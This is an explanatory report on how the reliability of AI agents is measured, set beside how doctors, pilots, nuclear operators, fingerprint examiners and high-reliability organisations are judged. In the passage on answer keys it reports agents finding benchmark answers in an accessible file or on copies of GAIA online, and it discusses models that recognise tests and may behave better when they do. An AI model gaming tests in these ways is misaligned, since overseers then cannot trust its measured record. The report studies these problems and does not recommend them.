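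Across repeated runs, every agent is more consistent in its mix of actions than in their order. Eight of the 15 agents lose no accuracy when tools fail, though this may be partly because the test is mild. All 15 lose some accuracy when the task is reworded, and they lose more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The airline system in τ-bench allows only a few actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request usually still chooses the right one. In GAIA's open-web tasks, the same misreading may lead to a completely different search.

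The paper's main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and hardly at all on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post about the preprint, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, a ratio of seven to one. Fortune (2026) gave the same ratio for τ-bench, but that does not fit the paper's finding that reliability rose more there than on GAIA. These figures predate the correction to outcome consistency.

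The group has since added newer models and says the pattern holds. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

The corrected scores justify less criticism of the agents' consistency than the paper makes. The four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency. If accuracy and consistency weight the tasks alike, the figures for the most accurate agent imply that it would succeed twice in a row on about 75 per cent of tasks. If it were equally likely to fail every task, this would be 64 per cent. Most of its failures are therefore on tasks that it usually fails. However, an agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it reliably fails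 most of the tasks it tries.

The overall score also depends more on accuracy than the researchers intended. For all 15 agents, the tracker's combined figure for predictability equals the Brier score, and an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.18 difference between the highest and lowest overall reliability scores. Some of the measured improvement in reliability is probably improvement in accuracy, which would make the gain in reliability apart from accuracy even smaller than the headline figure.

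### Disputes about the measures

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on new papers, objected to giving the dimensions equal weight. A bank would care much more about a wrong payment than about varying running costs, while a research assistant's employer might not. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by adopting the measures without a combined score, and recommends setting a minimum for the results before the runs begin. This seems better, because in an average, excellent robustness can make up for uninformative confidence reports.

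The reviewer also pointed out that a language model judged how serious each violation was, although nobody had fully established how well it did this. The harm scores look odd because Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, yet ten of the 15 agents in the tracker score 0.50 or less for harm. Such a score means that, in tasks where an agent commits violations, its worst violation is on average at least medium in severity.

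*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world. It also argues for judging an agent's whole course of action, not just the final result, which fits the example of the shop that charges a card too early.

A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable anyway once they are accurate enough, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think an agent working alone where mistakes are serious would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says that no current agent comes close to this accuracy.

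They also admit that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100 per cent in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

Both benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate such accuracy. By the 3/p rule, an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks would have shown only that it fails on fewer than about 11 per cent of such tasks. Running each task five times does not produce 130 independent trials, because all five runs share the same task.

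The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no benchmark whose main purpose was to measure robustness, and very little testing that ran the same task more than once.

ShellBench, a newer benchmark that draws on more than ten million anonymised interactions with agents, does repeat its tasks, with three runs of each. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the tasks involve ordinary emails, calendars and receipts, mixed with out-of-date information and phishing attempts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About a tenth of the attempts with broadly correct results still broke at least one safety requirement, so a tester who checked only results would have passed them.

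ShellBench also shows how much results depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56 per cent of the time in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1 per cent in Claude Code. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so a customer who runs the same model in a different scaffold may see quite different reliability.

### Time horizons

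METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports how success depends on the length of a task, whereas benchmarks such as GAIA mix tasks of different lengths. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. It indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them.

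On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, so a user who needed four successes in five could give it only much shorter tasks.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this decline. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the whole task. Success then decays like a radioactive element. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

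S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is again the formula for a constant failure rate, with human working time in place of hours of operation. It puts the 80 per cent horizon at 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon at about a seventh and the 99 per cent horizon at about a seventieth. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early results fairly well.

The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. The agent fails more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and less often on long ones.

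One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the agent couldn't do 16 per cent of the tasks of every length, and failed at a constant rate on the others, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 9 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, or 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would fit too, and two numbers are not enough to tell which is right. The cause matters to users because they can learn to recognise tasks that are beyond the agent, but if every minute carries a risk of failure, they can only give it shorter tasks.

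The 80 per cent figure also depends on the shape of METR's curve, which assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to a 99 per cent success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, whereas Ord's model gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but the gap between them shows how little a 50 per cent horizon reveals about highly reliable work. Like average accuracy, a 50 per cent horizon also does not show whether the agent would succeed on the same tasks again.

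Horizons have since grown beyond what METR can reliably measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent success horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A model that succeeds on nearly all the tasks has too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate starts to fall. METR would need longer tasks, and would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

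### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test which failures would appear at that scale. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so for each test request they estimated how likely the model was to produce a specified kind of bad response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They could do this even if the model never produced such a response during the test.

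Most requests have a negligible chance of producing the bad response, so the risk comes from the few worst ones. A larger sample will usually contain a worse request than a smaller one. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the highest flood in 1,000 years from 50 years of records. Jones and colleagues used their methods, known as extreme value theory.

Suppose that the worst of 100 test requests has a one in 10¹² chance of producing the bad response, and that the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests, and under the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a one in 1,000 chance, the worst of 100,000 about 3 per cent, and the worst of a million about 18 per cent. A tester who only counted bad responses would almost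 certainly have seen none in the first 1,000 requests and would have had no reason to expect trouble.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples and found them useful for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test. The method uses more information from each trial than the 3/p rule does, because it distinguishes trials that almost fail from those that come nowhere near failing.

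Like other statistical tests, the forecast relies on users sending the same sort of requests as the testers. Testers must also specify a bad behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so they cannot use the method to predict kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

### Answer keys and tests that agents recognise

A benchmark can only contain tasks that someone can grade. GAIA's questions have short answers and each τ-bench task has one correct final state, so both replace part of an open-ended domain with closed tasks. Much of what people want from agents, such as a good letter to an angry customer, has no answer key. The model that checks for violations in τ-bench also works from a list of rules, so it is likely to miss harm that no rule covers.

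Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 without such errors, and almost every agent looked more predictable on the 26. An agent looks overconfident when it is confident in correct work that gets marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks changed consistency less uniformly, because all runs of a task tend to get the same mark when its key is wrong.

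Agents that can browse the web sometimes find the answers to a benchmark. When the group inspected the scaffold it had used for GAIA, it found a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. In many other cases, the agent had gone straight to a website hosting a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer. The group removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies. It also found that folder names in the agent's file paths included the word "GAIA", which identified the task as a well-known test.

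Models can often recognise a test without such a clue. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on the same scale as the discrimination score above, where 0.5 is chance. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may well do better.

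A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if it does behave better when it detects a test, repeated runs may not reveal the difference, because it may detect the test every time. Its record would then be consistent but misleading, like that of the system in Salako and Zhao's work whose trials all repeat the first. Removing a benchmark's name from the file paths takes away one clue, but the tasks are still tidier than most real requests, and each still has a single right answer.

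## Examinations and error studies: how the reliability of people is judged

People can also tell when someone is testing them, and a trainee doctor probably takes more care when her supervisor is in the room. Professions still have to decide whom to trust with patients or passengers before the candidates have long records. Smith noted that people call one another reliable rather than correct. Professions judge that reliability through examinations, supervised practice, licences limited in scope and periodic rechecks.

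### How doctors and airline pilots qualify

After medical school, American doctors treat patients under supervision as residents and then take an examination for certification in their specialty (Medical Xpress, 2024). A state licence allows a doctor to practise any kind of medicine, but hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sets the certification examination for internal medicine, which deals with most adult illness that does not need surgery. Certificates it has issued since 1990 expire, so doctors who hold them have to recertify.

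An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying before she can join an airline crew. She must also pass written and flight tests and qualify separately on each type of airliner, so a Boeing 737 pilot cannot move to an Airbus A320 without another qualification. This restriction is roughly equivalent to a driverless car's operational design domain. She makes her first passenger flights beside a training pilot, and afterwards returns regularly to a simulator, where an examiner tests her on emergencies such as an engine failure at take-off.

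An examiner can test a pilot on only a few emergencies in a session and has to infer from them how the pilot would handle one that nobody rehearsed. This assumes that what the examiner sees, such as whether the pilot stays calm and deals with the most urgent problem first, will matter in other emergencies too. Researchers could test the assumption by comparing pilots' results with their later accidents, but fatal airline accidents are so rare that nearly every pilot, good or mediocre, retires without one. Hospital doctors regularly have patients who die, so researchers have many more outcomes to compare with doctors' exam results.

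### Examination scores and patients' deaths

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients) who had finished training between 2016 and 2018. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays by their patients, who had a median age of 79 and were insured by Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so that good hospitals could not distort the result by hiring high scorers, and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience.

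| Outcome | Average | Top quarter of examination scores compared with bottom quarter (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower (3.1 to 13.0) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower (5.7 to 13.0) |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower (0.4 to 6.7) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No significant difference |
| Length of stay | 3.6 days | No significant difference |
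| Specialist consultations per stay | 1.01 | 2.4% more (0.8 to 3.9) |

The percentages in the last column are relative. An 8 per cent reduction in a death rate of 3.5 per cent is about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 30-day reduction is much smaller in relative terms but comes to about 3.1 fewer deaths per 1,000, so the early difference seems to last, although both estimates are rough.

Gray and colleagues did not assign patients to doctors at random, so high scorers may have had healthier patients in ways the adjustments missed. Several of the researchers worked for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its examination matters. But the sample is large, and comparing doctors within the same hospital rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, differences between hospitals.

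A real difference between groups of doctors may still be little help in judging one doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US licensing examination and patients with five conditions, attributes 5 per cent of the variability in the risk of death to differences between doctors and 12 per cent to differences between hospitals. Examination scores can account for only part of that 5 per cent. A patient would probably gain more by choosing the right hospital than by choosing the doctor with the highest score.

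### What supervisors' ratings predict

At the end of residency, supervisors give each trainee "milestone" ratings. These cover competencies from knowledge and patient care to professionalism, whereas the certification examination assesses medical knowledge, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*. Gray and colleagues found that the ratings predicted none of the outcomes studied, even though supervisors watch trainees treat real patients. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7 per cent more likely to die within seven days than patients of poorly rated ones, with a confidence interval from 5.2 per cent less likely to 10.6 per cent more likely. A benefit as large as the examination's 8 per cent is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

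One possible reason is that every candidate takes the same examination, while supervisors at one hospital may rate more generously than those at another. The ratings may also measure qualities that are not reflected in death rates. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* followed trainees into their first year of independent work. Those with better ratings for professionalism and communication received better reviews from patients on every question about the doctor's behaviour. The same paper cites a study that linked low ratings to patients' complaints, and another that found no link between surgeons' ratings and complications.

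Examination scores do not predict some other measures of a doctor's performance. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, found that licensing scores predicted later examination results in family medicine but did not correlate with supervisors' ratings. Among doctors training in cancer and blood diseases, the scores again predicted examination results but not awards or publications. The evidence on deaths is important because these results alone could mean that examinations mostly measure skill at taking examinations.

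### Rechecking qualified doctors

The evidence for recertification is weaker. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the literature and found no strong support for the assumption that patients of certified or recertified internists do better. Doctors with older, lifetime certificates did not have to recertify, and few chose to. Those few may have been unusually conscientious, so even if their patients had done better, recertification might not have been the cause.

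ABIM now offers a continuing test, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, with quarterly progress reports. ABIM describes a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took it in 2022 and 2023, covering more than 260,000 of their patients' hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had a seven-day death rate 8 per cent lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, the same difference as for newly trained doctors.

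However, the researchers compared each doctor's scores with the outcomes of patients the doctor had treated in the two years before the test. The study therefore did not test whether scores predict later outcomes, and taking the test could not have improved those patients' care. The study suggests that a recheck can identify doctors whose patients fare worse, but it gives no evidence that requiring one saves lives. To find that out, researchers would need to compare later outcomes for the patients of similar doctors who did and did not have to recertify.

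### Assigning probabilities to operators' errors

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations need to know how likely an operator is to make a particular mistake, because in some accidents the reactor is safe only if its operators take the right action in time. A licence does not give this probability, so the engineers estimate it by human reliability analysis (HRA).

An analyst first breaks the operators' work into tasks, such as noticing an alarm or closing a valve. She gives each task a basic error probability p₀, drawn from tables, past data or expert judgement. She then multiplies it by factors for the conditions in which the operators would be working:

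p = p₀ × f₁ × f₂ × …

Suppose an operator working calmly closes the wrong valve once in 1,000 attempts. If stress doubles the probability and a confusing display multiplies it by ten, it becomes 2 per cent. If he is also short of time, another factor of ten makes it 20 per cent. One more factor of ten for poor training would give 200 per cent, which is impossible, so some methods multiply the odds of an error instead. With F for the product of all the factors, this gives

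p = p₀F / (1 + p₀(F − 1)),

which here comes to 67 per cent. The two formulas almost agree when errors are rare.

The analyst must also consider whether a colleague would catch the mistake. If a colleague misses one wrong valve in ten, the probability of an uncaught error falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but only if the two people err independently. A confusing display may mislead both of them, much as difficult inputs made several of Knight and Leveson's programs fail at once.

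*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared such predictions with the performance of real crews. Analysts using different methods predicted how operators would cope with simulated accidents, and crews then faced those accidents in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), after a pilot phase the study compared predictions and results for nine actions needed when a tube bursts in a steam generator and four needed when the generators lose their water supply. Earlier benchmarks compared methods with one another, but methods that agree may all be wrong in the same way. Boring, Forester and colleagues regard the comparison with data as the study's most notable difference from those benchmarks.

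According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, predictions of operator error were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and they were spread over nearly three orders of magnitude. They also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance on how to apply them. An error probability of one in 1,000 may therefore depend as much on who calculated it as on the operators.

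Simulator studies cannot confirm the estimates that human reliability analysis (HRA) gives for rare errors, though. If 15 crews all complete a task, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 18 per cent of such crews would fail. Comparing the estimates with simulator results is most informative for tasks that many crews find hard. HRA is probably more useful for finding out why a task is hard, and which display to redesign, than for estimating the error probability used to calculate the plant's risk.

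### Testing fingerprint examiners

Researchers can measure some experts' error rates directly by giving them cases with known answers. Fingerprint examiners compare a print left at a crime scene, which is often smudged or partial, with a clear print taken from a known person. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people once claimed that the method was infallible in experienced hands. Examiners have had little idea of their own error rates. In a survey described in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines estimated these rates. Some thought a false match impossible, while others put the false-match rate in pattern evidence as high as one in two, and 79 per cent could name no source for their estimate.

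*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results of a large test that Ulery and colleagues published in 2011. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. If the crime-scene print was clear enough to use, the examiner decided whether the two prints came from the same finger, came from different fingers, or did not allow a conclusion. To find difficult pairs from different fingers, the researchers searched for close resemblances in an FBI database of prints from more than 58 million people.

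Examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1 per cent of pairs from different fingers (the false positive rate) and wrongly declared 7.5 per cent of pairs from the same finger to be different (the false negative rate). They seem to avoid the error that could convict an innocent person, and make the opposite error more often as a result. No two examiners made a false positive error on the same pair, but 85 per cent of examiners made at least one false negative error.

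The proportion of an examiner's declared matches that are wrong depends on how many of the pairs she compares come from the same finger, as well as on her false positive rate. Suppose that rate is 0.1 per cent, and she compares 10,000 pairs and correctly declares a match for half of those that come from the same finger. If 5,000 pairs come from the same finger, she will declare about 2,500 true matches and five false ones. If only ten do, she will declare about five true matches and ten false ones, so two-thirds of her matches will be wrong. Her reliability therefore depends on the operational profile, as it does for software. A match is more likely to be wrong when she works through a long list of similar prints from a database than when she compares the prints of a suspect whom other evidence already implicates.

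The error rate also depends on whether inconclusive answers are counted in the total. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised a study in which handwriting examiners wrongly attributed samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 per cent. Without the inconclusive decisions, the rate is 114 of 3,166, or 3.6 per cent. He also objected that the researchers counted only definite wrong answers as errors, although examiners could answer "probably". The fingerprint rates also include inconclusive answers in the total. This suits someone who wants to know how often a comparison goes wrong, but a juror who has heard a definite answer needs to know how often definite answers are wrong.

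### The same prints seven months later

About seven months after the first test, Ulery and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had already judged, without telling them so. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their matches and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive. The examiners changed their decisions more often on pairs they rated difficult, so a laboratory could use those ratings to choose which cases to check again.

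The examiners repeated 30 per cent of their false exclusions and none of the four false matches they were retested on. The second result is encouraging for laboratories that have another person check each match, but with only four cases, the true repeat rate could be as high as about half, at 95 per cent confidence. A second examiner is less likely to catch a false exclusion, because different examiners often made that mistake on the same pair.

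Published error rates are averages for a profession, but a court hears from one examiner. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons in which 173 volunteer examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases, but a limited number of examiners made most of the errors. The average therefore overstates the typical examiner's error rate and greatly understates that of the weakest examiners. By the rule of three, a fingerprint examiner who wanted to show that her own false positive rate was below 0.1 per cent would have to judge about 3,000 pairs of prints from different fingers without a false match.

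### Expert testimony in American courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises its four requirements. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An error study such as the fingerprint test mainly helps establish whether the method is reliable. A method with a low error rate can still produce bad testimony if an examiner applies it carelessly or to a print of much worse quality than those in the study.

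The rule also admits testimony based mainly on experience. An official note to the rule requires such a witness to explain how her experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for her opinion, and how she has applied it to the facts (quoted in Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

Since 2023 the rule has made clear that the party offering testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Judges must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure that a method is reliable, but the rule does not specify how reliable it must be. Judges decide whether an error rate of one in 20 or one in 1,000 is good enough.

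### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when the witness presenting the output is not testifying as an expert. Furman, a judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who presents facial recognition results but merely "pressed the button". *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. English law, by contrast, has long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

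The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version it published in 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony. Lawyers for plaintiffs objected that the rule might cover surveillance footage and location data, which courts admit routinely. The US Department of Justice also opposed the rule, predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other critics feared that only rich litigants could afford the experts. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

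In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It prepared a narrower draft that covers only AI and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Bellin instead looks to hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thought hearsay rules probably did not apply, because their remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

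No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, reported that experts invited to the committee's October 2026 meeting struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

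### From human examinees to machines

A test with known answers works for machines as well as for people, because it measures errors without assuming anything about how the examinee reaches its answers. The note to the revised Rule 707 is based on a similar idea. Under the note, a court should usually find an AI system's method unproven if nobody can explain how the system reached a result, but an expert may overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and citing validation studies with low error rates. Judges should also consider whether the conditions of those studies were similar enough to the case, whether the training data represented the relevant population, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system.

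An examination score is harder to apply to a program. Everyone in Gray and colleagues' study had finished medical school and residency. They could all talk to a frightened patient, notice that he had become confused since the morning and call a colleague for help. The study found that among such people, those who knew more medicine had fewer patients die. If a program gets the same score, it can answer the questions, but the study included only doctors and so provides no evidence about the program's other abilities. This is the reference class problem again, because the link between scores and deaths holds for a class of trained people to which the program does not belong.

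The committee also notes that machines are difficult to cross-examine. A lawyer can ask a human expert what would have changed her mind, and the jury can judge her answer. A chatbot can answer questions, but its account of its reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the result. The committee suggests that opponents challenge the output with reports, data and their own experts, or show that the system has given inconsistent results before. It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

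A second opinion may also be less useful from a machine than from a person. No two fingerprint examiners made the same false match, so a laboratory can reasonably hope that a second examiner will catch the first one's error. A second copy of the same program has the same faults as the first, so it can't provide this check.

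## Field studies of organisations that seldom fail

People can catch one another's mistakes, so an organisation may be more reliable than anyone who works in it. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them, and the group came to call these organisations high reliability organisations (HROs).

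The first three organisations studied were the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because the researchers did not yet know enough to ask good questions. They watched people work instead. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They observed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

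### Work on a carrier

An aircraft carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, bombs and other planes. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half of the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months.

Rochlin and colleagues doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task involved in running an aircraft carrier. Manuals covered single tasks in detail but hardly mentioned how to fit them together, which differed from ship to ship. The researchers concluded that "the ship in operation is the only reliable 'manual'". The Carl Vinson had tried to install a computer system that needed an almost complete description of the ship's operations. In retrospect, the researchers thought such a description nearly impossible to produce without a special effort to collect the information.

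Crews preserve this unwritten knowledge by constantly training one another. Long-serving petty officers move between similar ships and teach newcomers, including the young officers they serve under. The researchers thought the high turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have followed carelessly.

The crew also checks its work repeatedly. To stop a landing aircraft, sailors set four machines that control the cables across the deck. If the machines are set for a heavier aircraft than the one landing, its hook can tear off, and if they are set for a lighter one, it can roll into the sea. Separate teams set the machines by hand in different compartments, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings.

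By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, four for each landing, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the rule of three, this gives 95 per cent confidence that wrong settings cause less than one loss in about 83,000 landings. Counting each setting as a separate trial would make the record look four times as strong, but the settings are not independent, because one mistake in the control tower could make all four wrong.

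Experienced crew members thought that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million settings, although the figure depends on people's memories. The Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so the data cannot show how often the checks prevented an accident.

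### Cases that the procedures leave out

Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced sailors listened to the constant talk on the ship's communication channels for anything that departed from the usual sequence, without following every word. A sailor who knows what a normal landing sounds like can notice a problem nobody has foreseen, as long as it makes something sound wrong.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations immediately if he sees a serious danger. Officers may later criticise his judgement, but they will not punish him for a mistake. He does not need to know how to solve the problem, because stopping gives other people time to find a solution.

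Roberts describes a similar flexibility in who makes decisions. Rank determines who decides in routine work, but in emergencies and very busy periods the people who know most about the problem decide, whatever their rank. Senior managers watch, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others later turned such observations into five principles. Members of a reliable organisation worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to the work as it happens, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise. A maintenance crew that follows the first principle would treat one loose bolt as a possible sign of a wider fault and check the other aircraft, even though the bolt had done no harm. AusIMM's *Applying high reliability organisational principles in the resources industry*, an article for mining professionals,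 points out that Weick and Sutcliffe were setting out a theory, not reporting a study of a particular organisation.

Letting a sailor stop a landing on an aircraft carrier works partly because stopping is nearly always safe. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that the airspace around a carrier is usually fairly empty, so an aircraft can go round again. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Those pilots cannot see enough of the system to choose safely, so somebody has to redesign the procedures or the runways. Leveson and colleagues add that workers who ignored procedures have prevented some accidents and caused others, and that people can usually tell which only in hindsight.

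### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow believed that some systems will have accidents whatever their staff do. He developed this view, known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A small fault there, together with the operators' misunderstanding of what was happening, quickly led to severe damage to the reactor.

Perrow blamed two properties of such systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly because there is little slack between parts. If a system has both properties, small failures will sometimes combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because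 they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

He also saw a conflict in managing such a system, because its complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while its tight coupling requires fixed responses under central control. Carrier crews partly resolve this by keeping a strict hierarchy but setting it aside when events move too fast.

Extra safety devices may not solve the problem either, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, managers were reassured by a second rubber seal behind the first, but the failure of the first seal led the second to fail too.

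Perrow's theory is hard to test because he never defined complexity and coupling precisely. He placed whole industries on a chart of the two properties, and admitted that he might have judged some of them partly by how often they had accidents. If so, we should expect the chart to fit the accident record. Leveson and colleagues argue that it still fits poorly. Perrow placed aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airlines have very few accidents, while mining is much lower on the chart and has always been dangerous.

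They think Perrow was wrong to classify industries instead of designs. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This criticism also weakens the Berkeley group's case against Perrow. If air traffic control is loosely coupled, its good record does not show that staff can overcome tight coupling.

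*Reconciliation can lead to better application*, a 2009 rejoinder to Perrow, reports that he still considered these accidents inevitable, even in organisations that followed high reliability practices.

### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The American nuclear arsenal seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory, since it was complex and dangerous but had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used it to compare the two theories. He searched the historical record for near-accidents, including some during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and found several previously unknown ones.

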